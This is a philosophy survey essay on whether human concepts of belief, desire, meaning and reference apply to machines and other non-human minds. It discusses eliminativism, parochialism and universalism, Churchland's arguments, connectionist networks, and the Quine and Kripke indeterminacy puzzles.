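# Do human concepts of mind and meaning apply to minds that are not human? Eliminativism and parochialism

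## Three views about how far human concepts of mind reach

The sentence "The system believes that it is being tested" describes a machine with a word, "believes", that people developed to explain one another. Philosophers disagree about whether such a sentence could ever be true. They disagree partly about machines and partly about the word, and the disagreement about the word is easier to see when the example is a person. If a job applicant suspects that the friendly receptionist is one of the interviewers, most people would say the applicant believes that she is being tested.

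Global eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs, in people or in anything else. A global eliminativist rejects both sentences, much as a modern doctor rejects "The patient has a demon", whoever the patient is. Parochialism is the view that the concept of belief applies only to human beings and perhaps to creatures very like them. A parochialist can accept the sentence about the applicant on ordinary evidence and still reject the one about the system, however capable the system is. Universalism is the view that the same concept applies to any mind or agent, whatever it is made of. A universalist holds that if the system is an agent, it has some beliefs, and that whether it has this one is a question of fact, as it is for the applicant.

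A parochialist who holds that the concept of belief applies only to human beings must also reject the statements that a system does *not* realise that it is being tested, or that the testers have fooled it. Both describe the system as a mind whose beliefs have a gap or a mistake in them. On this view, an engineer who wants to report what happened needs other words.

This report uses three names to organize positions that philosophers hold under many labels. Some authors use these names for other things, so it helps to understand the basic notions before comparing usage.

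### Folk psychology and propositional attitudes

Philosophers use the term *folk psychology* for the ordinary practice of explaining what people do by what they think and want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists several other names for it, including "belief-desire psychology" and "Homo sapiens psychology", the second of which raises the question of whether the practice applies only to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical generalisation: if someone wants X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. For example, an applicant who wants a job and believes that courtesy to the receptionist is the best way to get it will tend to be courteous. An observer can use this reasoning to predict what she will do or to explain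 what she did.

The three views do not depend on folk psychology being literally a theory in which beliefs and desires are the unobserved causes of behaviour, though many philosophers think it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism points out that an eliminativist needs only the weaker assumption that people have concepts of mental states and that, according to those concepts, the states have certain properties. If nothing has the properties, the concept applies to nothing.

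Belief and desire are the standard examples of *propositional attitudes*, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a whole sentence states. One person may believe that the applicant is being tested, another may hope so, and a third may doubt it. The part after "that" gives the *content* of the state, which is what the thought is about and how it represents that thing. On the ordinary conception, a belief has causes and effects, since evidence produces it and it combines with desires to produce behaviour. It also has a meaning, and so can be true or false.

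A machine could in principle have one of these two sorts of property without the other. A program might contain a state that responds to the signs of a test and changes the program's output. It is a further question whether that state *means* that a test is under way, and answering it requires a second family of concepts.

### Truth and reference

Beliefs, desires and intentions are the folk categories. The semantic categories are those people use to describe meaning, above all truth, reference and content. Gamester and Williams (2021), in *Radical parochialism about reference*, give an example of how reference and truth fit together. The name "Boris Johnson" refers to one man, and the predicate "is a Tory" is true of Tories and nothing else. The rule connecting them is that a sentence consisting of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers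 to. So "Boris Johnson is a Tory" is true if and only if Boris Johnson is a Tory.

That last clause states the sentence's *truth conditions*, the circumstances in which it would be true. Reference is the relation between a part of the sentence and a thing in the world. The same analysis applies to what the system supposedly believes. "The system" refers to a particular program, "is being tested" is true of whatever someone is testing, and the whole sentence is true exactly when someone is testing that program.

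Nothing so far explains why the name refers to that man and nobody else. This is a question in *metasemantics*, the study of what gives a word or thought its content. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, mention possible answers including speakers' intentions, a community's conventions and causal connections to the environment.

### The views as claims about range

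The three views differ about which creatures a concept covers. For belief, the question is what condition completes the statement "For any possible subject, that subject believes that p if and only if ...", where p is any proposition, and which subjects meet that condition. A global eliminativist expects that no subject will meet a condition that captures what people ordinarily mean by belief. A parochialist expects the condition to tie belief to human beings or their near relatives. A universalist expects a condition with no such tie, which every agent meets for some propositions, though the propositions differ between agents.

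Some theories are already stated for all possible subjects. Pautz (2021), in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, begins a statement of J. Robert G. Williams's theory with the words "For any possible subject A". On that theory, a subject believes that p if it has an inner state that plays the role of a belief, and if the interpretation that makes the subject most rational assigns p to that state. Although the theory is universal in form, some of its current content is based on humans. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, observes that the usual theories of rationality were "designed for the human case" and seem to presuppose, for example, that beliefs have a language-like structure. To say what an alien psychology represents, we would need an account of alien rationality, or an account of rationality that presupposes nothing about any particular creature,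 and Williams thinks that neither is readily available.

*Functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system, can support either applying human concepts of mind to machines or withholding them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions by where the description of the role comes from. Psychofunctionalism takes it from an empirical theory of human cognition, so a psychofunctionalist may well deny beliefs to an artificial system that works very differently inside. The philosopher David Lewis's version takes it from the platitudes of folk psychology, such as the one about wanting X and doing Y, and looks for whatever states fit, which might include states of a machine. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a similar working test for language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very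 large amounts of writing. A researcher checks a candidate state inside the model against three sets of conditions, one each for belief, desire and intention. If the state meets exactly one set, the researcher classifies it accordingly. The paper expresses doubt that researchers' present tools can carry out the test reliably, but the test itself is not restricted to humans.

Parochialists have to say where human concepts of mind stop applying. The home domain of folk psychology, the range of creatures for which people developed it and among which it works, already includes some animals. *Folk psychology and Alexa* (2018) quotes Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, defining folk psychology as a framework for dealing with "humans and the higher animals". Dog owners, for example, explain what their dogs do by what the dogs want. So parochialists need some measure of likeness to humans,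 and the border may be gradual. Stephen Stich (1983) offers one starting point in *A Content Theory of Belief*, where he proposes that a speaker describes another's belief by relating it to a belief that the speaker might have.

Eliminativism is open to a different confusion, because people give up concepts in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts light with demons. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they drastically revised their idea of it, but nobody concluded that light did not exist. People did reject demons, because nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles them closely enough to be called by that name. Weeds are a third case. They exist, but the category has no place in botany because it cuts across natural kinds of plant and depends on what gardeners want. Some philosophers use "eliminativism" for the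 claim that a mental category is like that of weeds. Paul Griffiths, for example, wants to drop "emotion" from scientific psychology because it groups quick automatic states such as fear with more reflective ones such as jealousy and a third group whose character comes from culture.

Global eliminativism about belief is the claim that beliefs, like demons, do not exist. Stich allows that the concepts of folk psychology may "turn out to be true of nothing". Another view is that beliefs are like weeds, which exist but are not a scientific category. Someone who holds this view can still truly say that the applicant believes she is being tested, without using "belief" as a scientific term.

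### One family of concepts without the other

"Global" refers to the range of creatures, not the range of concepts. A person can be a global eliminativist about one family of concepts and hold a milder view about another. Stich and Ravenscroft, for example, treat denying that there are conscious states as a different kind of eliminativism from denying that there are beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about meaning also has its own literature, which includes *Semantic Eliminativism and the Theory-Theory of Linguistic Understanding*.

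An example from Gamester and Williams shows how a philosopher could keep belief while dropping reference, which may sound odd because a belief has to be about something. They imagine a scheme of reference that swaps Boris Johnson with a toothbrush, so that the name "Boris Johnson" refers to the toothbrush. The predicate "is a Tory" is now true of whatever the swap puts in the place of a Tory. It is true of the toothbrush if Johnson is a Tory, and it stays true of all the other Tories, whom the swap leaves alone. The sentence "Boris Johnson is a Tory" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, even though its name and predicate are interpreted differently. So a philosopher could say that beliefs are real and have truth conditions, while denying that there are real relations of reference between the parts of a belief and the world.

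The opposite combination, rejecting belief while relying on reference, is at least as natural. Churchland argues that there are no beliefs because the theory that describes them is false. As Pinder points out, this argument assumes that if words like "belief" refer to anything, they refer to things that fit the folk theory or come close to fitting it.

A mixed position about machines is also possible, on which the concept of content applies to them in some broad sense, but belief and desire largely do not, and truth may not either. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the AI systems people know have nothing like desires, and have states that are like beliefs only by analogy. But they take seriously the idea that these systems' outputs have content, perhaps content that no human sentence expresses. They write that if GPT-3, an early language model, means anything at all, its outputs might have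 contents without truth conditions.

Some combinations of views are harder to hold than others. A philosopher who thinks that nothing has content of any kind cannot keep the ordinary concept of belief, because that concept includes having a content. The philosopher would be left with an inner state that has causes and effects, and would need a new concept for it.

### "Parochial" as a doctrine and as a reproach

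Philosophers of AI often use "parochial" as a criticism, as in everyday English. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, quotes an earlier book in which Cappelen and Dever complain that existing accounts of what determines content are "too parochial", because they concentrate on accidental features of human communication. They mean that these accounts mistake human features for universal ones. Eklund raises a similar worry about Donald Davidson, who wrote as though no sentence could work without predication, and David Lewis, who declared that "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics." Eklund asks what, beyond acquaintance with familiar languages, entitles anyone to make such claims about every possible language.

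A person who makes this complaint need not be a parochialist, and is often a universalist. The universalist remedy for an account that leans too heavily on human features is to remove those features and state the account more generally, as Cappelen and Dever did in their earlier book. The other remedy, which they explore in their later paper, is to accept that machines may need a fundamentally different kind of account. This is closer to parochialism, the doctrine that the concept itself is limited. A parochialist about belief thinks that a theory that confines belief to humans is correct.

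Gamester and Williams use "parochialism" in yet another sense. They imagine two communities, one measuring in feet and the other in metres, that never mention their units. The first insists that a table's length is 6.6, the second that it is 2, and their quarrel is merely verbal. Gamester and Williams call the thesis that talk of reference is like this radical parochialism. On this view, "Boris Johnson" does refer to the man, but a community that used "refers" for a relation between the name and a toothbrush could explain everything that reference is meant to explain. The thesis is about why people care about one relation rather than another. It leaves open whether the words of a Martian or a machine refer to anything, which is the question that parochialism about range answers.

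### Machines that are too simple

Many people who would deny that the system believes anything are neither eliminativists nor parochialists. They think that present machines lack something that a mind requires. One well-known objection is that a language model may take in only text, so it is unclear how it could understand anything about the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer it. The title thesis of *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* is likewise about language models, and does not deny that human speech has meaning.

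A universalist can accept every such denial. If belief requires perception, for example, then a machine without perception has no beliefs, and neither does a person without perception. The positions differ in what would change the speaker's mind. Someone who thinks that the system is too simple should reconsider when engineers supply the missing capacity. A parochialist will reconsider only if the change makes the system more like a human being in the respects that determine where the concepts stop applying, which a gain in capability alone may not do. A global eliminativist has no reason to reconsider, since on that view nobody has beliefs, including humans.

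The label "eliminativist" can hide these differences. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) describes an imaginary robotics engineer, John, who is a "psychological eliminativist" about robots because he holds that they have no mental states. John might be a parochialist, or a universalist who thinks the robots he has encountered don't meet the standard for having a mind.

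John can also keep talking as if the robot had beliefs, because whether a description is true is a separate question from whether it is appropriate to use. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates these questions, and one of the frameworks he examines treats talk of a language model's beliefs as false but useful, somewhat like talk about a character in a novel. An engineer who holds any of the three views might therefore write "The system believes that it is being tested" in a report, and colleagues would have to ask how literally the engineer meant it.

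## The argument that there are no beliefs or desires

If nobody has ever believed anything, then the sentences about the system and the job applicant are false for the same reason. Churchland (1981) gave the best-known argument that there are no beliefs or desires in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He argues that folk psychology is a theory, and quite probably a false one. He expects neuroscience to replace it with a theory that does not include beliefs and desires, much as chemistry does not include the alchemists' spirits.

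### Churchland's argument

Churchland's first premise is that folk psychology is an empirical theory, which evidence could overturn. People explain what others do by citing their beliefs, desires and fears, and he argues that such explanations presuppose laws, at least rough ones. He writes several of them out:

- If someone fears that p, she desires that not-p.
- If someone hopes that p and discovers that p, she is pleased that p.
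- If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that q.
- If someone desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring it about that q, then, barring conflicting desires or better strategies, she brings it about that q.

Churchland's laws resemble laws of physics in form. A body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, whatever numbers m and f stand for, and physicists use arithmetic to work out the result. Churchland's laws hold whatever propositions p and q stand for, and the result is worked out with logic instead of arithmetic.

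A theory can be so familiar that it doesn't seem like one. Churchland points out that common sense once included the theory that the sphere of the heavens turns once a day, and people who held it thought they could see it turning.

The next premise is that words such as "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the laws in which they occur, as the terms of other theories do. One result is that ascribing a belief to someone is proposing a hypothesis, which is worth accepting if it explains her behaviour better than its rivals do. Another is that introspection has no special authority. Many people would object that they can simply notice their own beliefs. On Churchland's account, they are applying folk psychology to themselves, and they could be as wrong as the people who thought they saw the heavens turning around the earth.

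Churchland then argues that folk psychology does badly by the standards people apply to other theories. It leaves a great deal unexplained. Knowing what a person believes and wants is little help in explaining why she sleeps, how she remembers the right thing at the right moment, how she hits a moving car with a snowball, or how her brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from two flat images. He adds mental illness, creative imagination and differences in intelligence. Learning is a special difficulty. In folk-psychological terms, learning is a matter of acquiring and rearranging propositional attitudes. But infants have to learn how to form and use such attitudes in the first place, and they cannot do that by using them. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thinks that thought has a language-like form from birth, would deny this.)

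The history of folk psychology is no more encouraging. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and they have limited such explanations to humans and the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. Churchland thinks that even there, people today are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was.

Churchland thinks folk psychology's worst failing is its poor fit with the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together give a single, though incomplete, account of the human body and what it can do. Belief and desire have no place in that account, and he sees little sign that anyone will find one. He compares folk psychology to alchemy as modern chemistry was taking shape.

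His conclusion is more cautious than his tone. He claims only that a theory with this record is a "serious candidate for outright elimination", and he allows that neuroscientists may yet find states that match beliefs.

He also sketches a possible replacement. Neuroscientists might come to describe a brain's state as a solid figure in an abstract space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how such figures move and change. A sentence that a person would confidently agree to would then be a projection of the figure onto one dimension, like a shadow. The sentence would carry some information about the person's brain, which would explain why talk of beliefs works as well as it does. But the laws would apply to the figures, and there would be no state of believing that p for them to apply to.

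Functionalists reply that if a belief is whatever plays a certain role, then discoveries about neurons alone cannot show that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have made the same move. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" to mean tending to shine, to melt when hot and so on, whatever the basis of those tendencies, and so saved a theory that deserved to be abandoned. The example shows that a functional definition can protect a useless category. It is less clear that it can protect an empty one, because some things really do shine and melt when hot. The redefined category is more like "weed", which applies to real plants, than like "demon", which applies to nothing.

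### Two small networks

Churchland's complaints are broad. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, pick out one feature that people assume beliefs have and describe a kind of system that lacks it. They argue only that if human memory works like a certain kind of artificial neural network, then there are no beliefs. They leave open whether it does, and note that an opponent could instead treat the argument as a reason to doubt that memory works like these networks.

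The argument concerns an assumption that Stich had named *propositional modularity* in a 1983 book. The assumption is that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, and that each can affect what a person thinks and does while others play no part. Henry, for instance, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Their other main example concerns Inspector Clouseau. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. People assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, and that he might have used the one about the hotel without thinking about the train. They make the same assumption about desires. If Alice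 wanted to send some e-mails and also wanted to talk to her assistant, she may have gone to the office only because of the second desire.

Older psychological models of memory fit this picture. In a semantic network, for example, every stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts that make it up. A programmer can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing anything else.

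Ramsey and colleagues wanted a model that did a similar job in a different way. Their Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on sixteen propositions, ten of them true, such as "Fish have gills", and six false, such as "Cats have gills". They used backpropagation, which adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) and a number for each hidden and output unit (its bias). They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

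If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual in such networks, the network has 64 weights leading into the hidden units, four leading out of them, and five biases. These 73 numbers produce the answers to all sixteen propositions. The network also responded correctly to "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

Ramsey and colleagues then point out that no particular weight or hidden unit in the network holds the information that dogs have fur, since each of them helps encode many propositions. They also think that the question about Clouseau has no clear meaning when asked about the network. If the network gives the right answer to "Cats have fur", we can't ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a part or was idle, because no part of the network represents that proposition and could be active or inactive.

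They make the point again with Network B, which they trained on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be an extra node. Network B differs from Network A in many places, and none of the differences is the representation of "Fish have eggs". (Two networks trained on the *same* sixteen propositions from different starting weights would usually differ as well, so the comparison may show less about the seventeenth proposition than it seems to.)

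The comparison supports a further argument, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Fodor. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly more or fewer propositions. But these networks share no feature that could be described in terms of weights and biases and used in a scientific law. In ordinary life, we can generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur. Seen as networks of this kind, those people would form what they call "a chaotically disjunctive set".

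### Looking for the beliefs elsewhere in the network

Critics have suggested looking for beliefs elsewhere in the network, such as in the activity of its hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and that pattern might be the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the pattern lasts only as long as the input does, and that a network can have only one at a time. But most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things they hardly ever think about.

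A lasting disposition to produce the pattern also differs from a belief, because the same weights and biases underlie all of the network's dispositions. One disposition therefore cannot produce an effect while another plays no part, as one of Clouseau's two beliefs can.

The objection that Ramsey and colleagues find hardest to rule out is that the network may store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone looking through the memory would struggle to locate the sentence, but an expert could erase it and leave other sentences intact. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that their networks do nothing similar, and that finding such storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to the critic to find it. Forster and Saidel argued in 1994 that more sophisticated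 analysis can pick out the stored information that makes a causal difference. Researchers now test for separate beliefs in language models, which are vastly larger networks.

The argument also depends on treating the network as a rival to psychological models that include beliefs. If the network model only describes the hardware on which a system of beliefs runs, the two don't conflict, just as a program doesn't conflict with the circuits that run it. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly warns that a theory of networks may fail to vindicate folk psychology without showing it to be false, just as quantum physics neither vindicates nor abolishes tables and chairs.

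Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that the ordinary concept of belief requires less than propositional modularity. The Clouseau example suggests that people do assume something like it, but it is hard to say how essential that assumption is to the concept. If scientists announced that there was no fact about which belief Clouseau had used, many people would probably conclude that beliefs are less separate than they had thought. They could still say that he believed the hotel was closed.

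### Whether folk psychology is a theory

A more general way to resist both arguments is to deny that folk psychology is a theory. According to the *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed, people predict one another by using their own minds as models. To predict what the job applicant will do, an observer imagines wanting the job and suspecting the receptionist, lets her own decision-making run on these pretend states without acting on the result, and finds that she would be polite. She doesn't need laws about how people in general behave. If this is how people understand each other, there may be no theory of mind that could turn out to be false.

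Both sides appeal to research on children. Three-year-olds have trouble ascribing false beliefs to others, which makes sense if they are simulating other people's minds using their own knowledge. Defenders of the theory view reply that children pass through stages that resemble learning a theory, and seem to ascribe beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others.

An eliminativist doesn't need to win this dispute, because her argument could rest on a mistaken concept of belief instead of a mistaken theory. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that "folk psychology" can mean either whatever process produces people's predictions or the generalisations about belief and desire that people would accept if they heard them stated. Simulation is an account of the process, but an observer who simulates the applicant still has a concept of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia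 of Philosophy's entry on eliminative materialism describes how that concept could be mistaken. The decision-making system might run on states that are nothing like beliefs, which people wrongly conceive of as beliefs. Their predictions would still be accurate, because the observer and the person she observes have the same kind of system, but there would be no beliefs.

Giving up the premise weakens the case for eliminativism, though. Churchland's complaints about missing explanations and lack of progress are aimed at a theory, and they have much less force against a skill. Nobody faults swimming for not explaining tides or for being thousands of years old. If folk psychology is mainly a skill, an eliminativist has to rely on its poor fit with neuroscience and on arguments like that of Ramsey and colleagues.

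Bogdan (2015) regards folk psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and denies that it includes any commitment to how the mind works inside. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, compare it to a collection of technologies, which people might abandon because they found something more useful, rather than because it failed a scientific test. They doubt that neuroscience could supply a more useful replacement. A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and a true theory of it might be far too complicated to use in conversation. People still talk in Newtonian terms even though Einstein's theory is better. This is a good reason to expect people to keep talking about beliefs, but little reason to think that beliefs exist, because a way of talking can survive by being convenient.

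### Whether folk psychology is a bad theory

Even if folk psychology is a theory, its failure to explain sleep and memory is weak evidence against it. Defenders such as Terence Horgan and James Woodward reply that an incomplete theory need not be false, and probably no one ever used beliefs and desires to explain what sleep is for. Churchland partly agrees, writing that these failures show that folk psychology is superficial, but not yet that it is false. The objection about learning is more serious, because people do explain much of what others learn by what the learners come to believe. But at most it shows that some learning, including the earliest, is of a different kind.

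The charge of stagnation has grown weaker since 1981. Stich, in *Replies to Critics*, points to work on the systematic errors people make in forming beliefs and preferences, and to research on how children come to understand other minds and why autistic children have difficulty with this. The second field, he writes, is "up to its ears in talk of beliefs and desires". This is a considerable concession, because he had argued in his 1983 book that such concepts would have no role in scientific psychology. He adds, however, that these scientists might be using the familiar words for a different notion of their own.

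Folk psychology also succeeds in daily life. If two people agree to meet outside a station at noon on Friday, an outsider who knows what they believe and want can usually predict where they will be. Patricia Kitcher, Fodor and others argue that the best explanation for this success is that folk psychology is roughly true. Eliminativists reply that false theories often look successful to the people who use them. Stich, in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, cites experiments on people's everyday understanding of motion. Many subjects relied on ideas closer to medieval physics than to Newton's, yet they could still find their way around.

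The comparison with physics gives eliminativism only limited support. People with medieval ideas about motion are wrong about why a ball keeps moving after it leaves the hand, but they are right that there is a ball and often right about where it will land. People who predict behavior by attributing beliefs could have the same limited success while being wrong in many ways about what beliefs are like. Their success would be harder to explain if nothing in people's heads corresponded to the beliefs others attribute to them. Churchland's own sketch, in which sentences are shadows of something more complicated, includes such a correspondence, though it is a separate question whether that more complicated thing should be called a belief.

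### From a false theory to no beliefs

Eliminativists often argue that beliefs and desires do not exist because they will play no part in a mature science of human behaviour. Stich observes that it is far from clear how this argument is supposed to work. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with the example of Ptolemy, whose theory of the planets was badly mistaken. Nobody thinks Copernicus showed that Ptolemy's planets did not exist.

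Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out what is missing. In slightly simplified form, their reconstruction of the eliminativist's argument is:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and "belief" is one of its central terms.
2. Folk psychology is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory ascribes to it, so the central terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
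4. Therefore "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. Therefore there are no beliefs.

The third step is a theory of reference, which does not come from neuroscience. The philosopher William Lycan accepts the first step and thinks the second may well be true, but he has a different theory of reference. He holds that a term's reference depends on the causal history of its use. People were in contact with something, introduced a word for it and passed the word on, and the word refers to that thing even if most of what they thought about it was wrong. Lycan expects "belief" to refer to some kind of inner state that carries information and has perhaps only a few of the properties people ascribe to beliefs, so he concludes that beliefs exist.

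Bishop and Stich think Lycan's argument has the same gap as the eliminativist's. Both arguments need the fifth step, which looks trivial, and Bishop and Stich agree that any relation worth calling reference must satisfy it. But the eliminativist and Lycan have each picked a particular relation between words and things, and neither has shown that the relation they picked satisfies the step, so although they can't both be right, they may both be wrong.

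Stich's own earlier argument had the same weakness. According to *Stich and His Critics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he had tacitly assumed that "belief" fails to refer if enough of what people think about beliefs is false. He later concluded that there is no single correct account of reference, which leaves both the eliminativist and Lycan unable to settle whether "belief" refers.

The encyclopedia entry contains the sensible reply that people can recognise that "demon" and "black bile" refer to nothing without a finished theory of reference. Ramsey and colleagues take a similar approach. They compare the old posits with the new ones and admit that how different they are is "a judgment call". This seems right about how people decide such cases, but it makes the case against belief less secure than the case against demons. Network A does store information about dogs, which it acquired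 in training and which leads it to give correct answers. People expect this of a belief, though they also expect separate states, which the network lacks.

### Minds that the argument does not reach

Even if all these replies fail and no human being has ever believed anything, it would not follow that nothing has beliefs. Churchland describes folk psychology as a theory of "how we and the higher animals work", and the replacement he imagines covers all terrestrial brains, but his evidence is about human beings. The argument of Ramsey and colleagues depends on how a system stores information, so it would apply to any machine or brain that stores information as Network A does, but not to systems that store it in other ways.

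As a toy example, suppose a program looks after a greenhouse and keeps two lists of English sentences. The first list contains sentences that its sensors add and remove, such as "The soil is dry", and conditionals such as "If I open the valve, the soil will be wet". The second list contains goals, such as "The soil will be wet". Whenever the first list contains both "P" and "If P, then Q", the program adds "Q" to that list. Whenever the second list contains a goal "G" and the first contains "If I do A, then G", the program does A if it can. It also logs the sentences it uses at each step.

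The laws that Churchland wrote down for belief and desire describe this machine rather well, because its programmer built them in. The sentences are separate, so an operator can delete one and leave the rest alone, as Henry lost his memory of the car keys. If the first list contains two sentences, either of which would have led the program to open the valve, an operator can check the log to see which one it used. Ramsey and colleagues mention psychologists' models in which human memory works roughly like this, with sentence-like strings of symbols that move in and out of a central processor. If neuroscientists showed that human memory is instead like Network A, folk psychology could be false of humans but true of the greenhouse program.

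Whether the program would then have beliefs depends partly on the theory of reference. If "belief" refers to whatever has most of the properties in the folk theory, the sentences on the first list look like good candidates, since Churchland's laws begin with "for any x" and do not mention human beings. If Lycan is right that "belief" refers to the kind of state people have been in contact with all along, humans have beliefs and the greenhouse program may not, however well it fits the laws. Neither theory implies that nothing has beliefs.

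The program may be far too simple to have a mind, or its sentences may mean something only to its programmer. But neither objection follows from anything that Churchland or Ramsey and colleagues have said about the brain.

Churchland does make one broader criticism, that functionalists assume belief and desire express the important features shared by all cognitive systems, when "they may not". This is a fair criticism of someone who takes universalism for granted, but Churchland does not claim here that universalism is false.

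An eliminativist who argues that humans have no beliefs needs a further premise to conclude that nothing has them, namely that nothing else meets the conditions for having beliefs. For the conclusion to cover anything engineers might build, the premise must be that nothing *could* meet those conditions. One way to defend it is to show that any system capable of thought must be organised in a way that rules out beliefs, but studying the brains on one planet cannot establish that. The other way is to find a fault in the concept of belief itself. Dennett argued this way about pain. He claimed that the ordinary concept requires pain to be awful by its nature and also requires people to be infallible about whether they are in pain. Some patients on morphine report intense pain that they do not mind, so the two requirements cannot both hold. The concept of belief is most likely to have such a fault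 in its requirement that beliefs have content. If nothing can have content, the sentences in the greenhouse program are not beliefs, for the same reason that human brain states are not.

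## The argument that nothing has meaning, truth or reference

If nothing could have content, no mind of any kind would have beliefs, and nobody would need to look inside one to find out. Several well-known arguments seem to lead to this conclusion, but they support three different claims:

- No fact settles what a word or thought means. W. V. Quine argued for a version of this claim, and so does the sceptic in Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein.
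- Meanings are real, but a science of language can describe them without mentioning truth or reference. Noam Chomsky and Paul Pietroski hold this view.
- Nothing has content at all. Alex Rosenberg defends this claim, which is global eliminativism about content.

Someone who accepts one of these claims can reject the others. Pietroski, for example, thinks that people have thoughts that can be true or false.

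### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a likely translation. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when there isn't one.

But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit. A speaker whose word referred to those parts would agree and disagree on exactly the same occasions as one whose word referred to rabbits. The linguist might point at the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would rule out parts only if the linguist has correctly translated the speaker's expression as "is the same as". If the expression means "belongs with", the speaker has agreed that the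 ear belongs with the foot, which is also correct.

Quine thinks linguists could build a complete translation manual on either choice, and that both manuals would fit everything the speakers would ever say. He concludes that there is nothing further for a manual to be right about, which is a stronger claim than that linguists can't find out which manual is right. In the example of Boris Johnson and the toothbrush, too, changing what one expression refers to makes no difference because a change elsewhere compensates for it.

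Both manuals make each whole sentence true in the same circumstances, so the example threatens reference more than truth conditions. (Quine had other grounds for thinking that translations of whole sentences could diverge too.) He allows only behaviour as evidence, his reason being that children learn a language from what other people do. That is a good reason to think that differences in meaning must show up somewhere in behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that nothing else, such as how the speaker's visual system picks out objects, could help settle what a word refers to.

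### Plus and quus

Kripke's sceptic, who appears in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), allows more evidence. The person whose words are in question may consult her own mind, her whole history and anything else she likes. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes the basic case. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic asks how she knows that by "+" she used to mean plus, and not another function, quus:

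- If x and y are both less than 57, then x quus y is the sum of x and y.
- Otherwise, x quus y is 5.

All of her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to keep using "+" as she did before. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but disputes which function her symbol stood for.

People ordinarily assume that once someone grasps the rule for addition, the rule determines the right answer to every addition problem, including those she has never considered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that this assumption extends to other words. The rule for "green" is supposed to settle which things the word applies to, including things nobody has seen yet. So if the sceptic is right about "+", the problem affects the whole language.

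She might say that she once gave herself instructions, such as "count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result". But the sceptic can ask the same question about "count", by which she might have meant something that differs from counting when a heap is large enough.

A more promising answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum, so she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three difficulties that Kripke raises. First, her dispositions are finite, and some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Second, she may be disposed to make systematic errors. If she regularly forgets to carry, her answers fit some function other than addition, but people would still say that she means addition and gets it wrong. Third, what she means is supposed to settle which answer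 she should give, and her dispositions settle only which answer she will give.

The remaining option is that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic kind of mental state that nobody can explain in other terms. Kripke allows that this view may be irrefutable, but he finds it desperate and mysterious.

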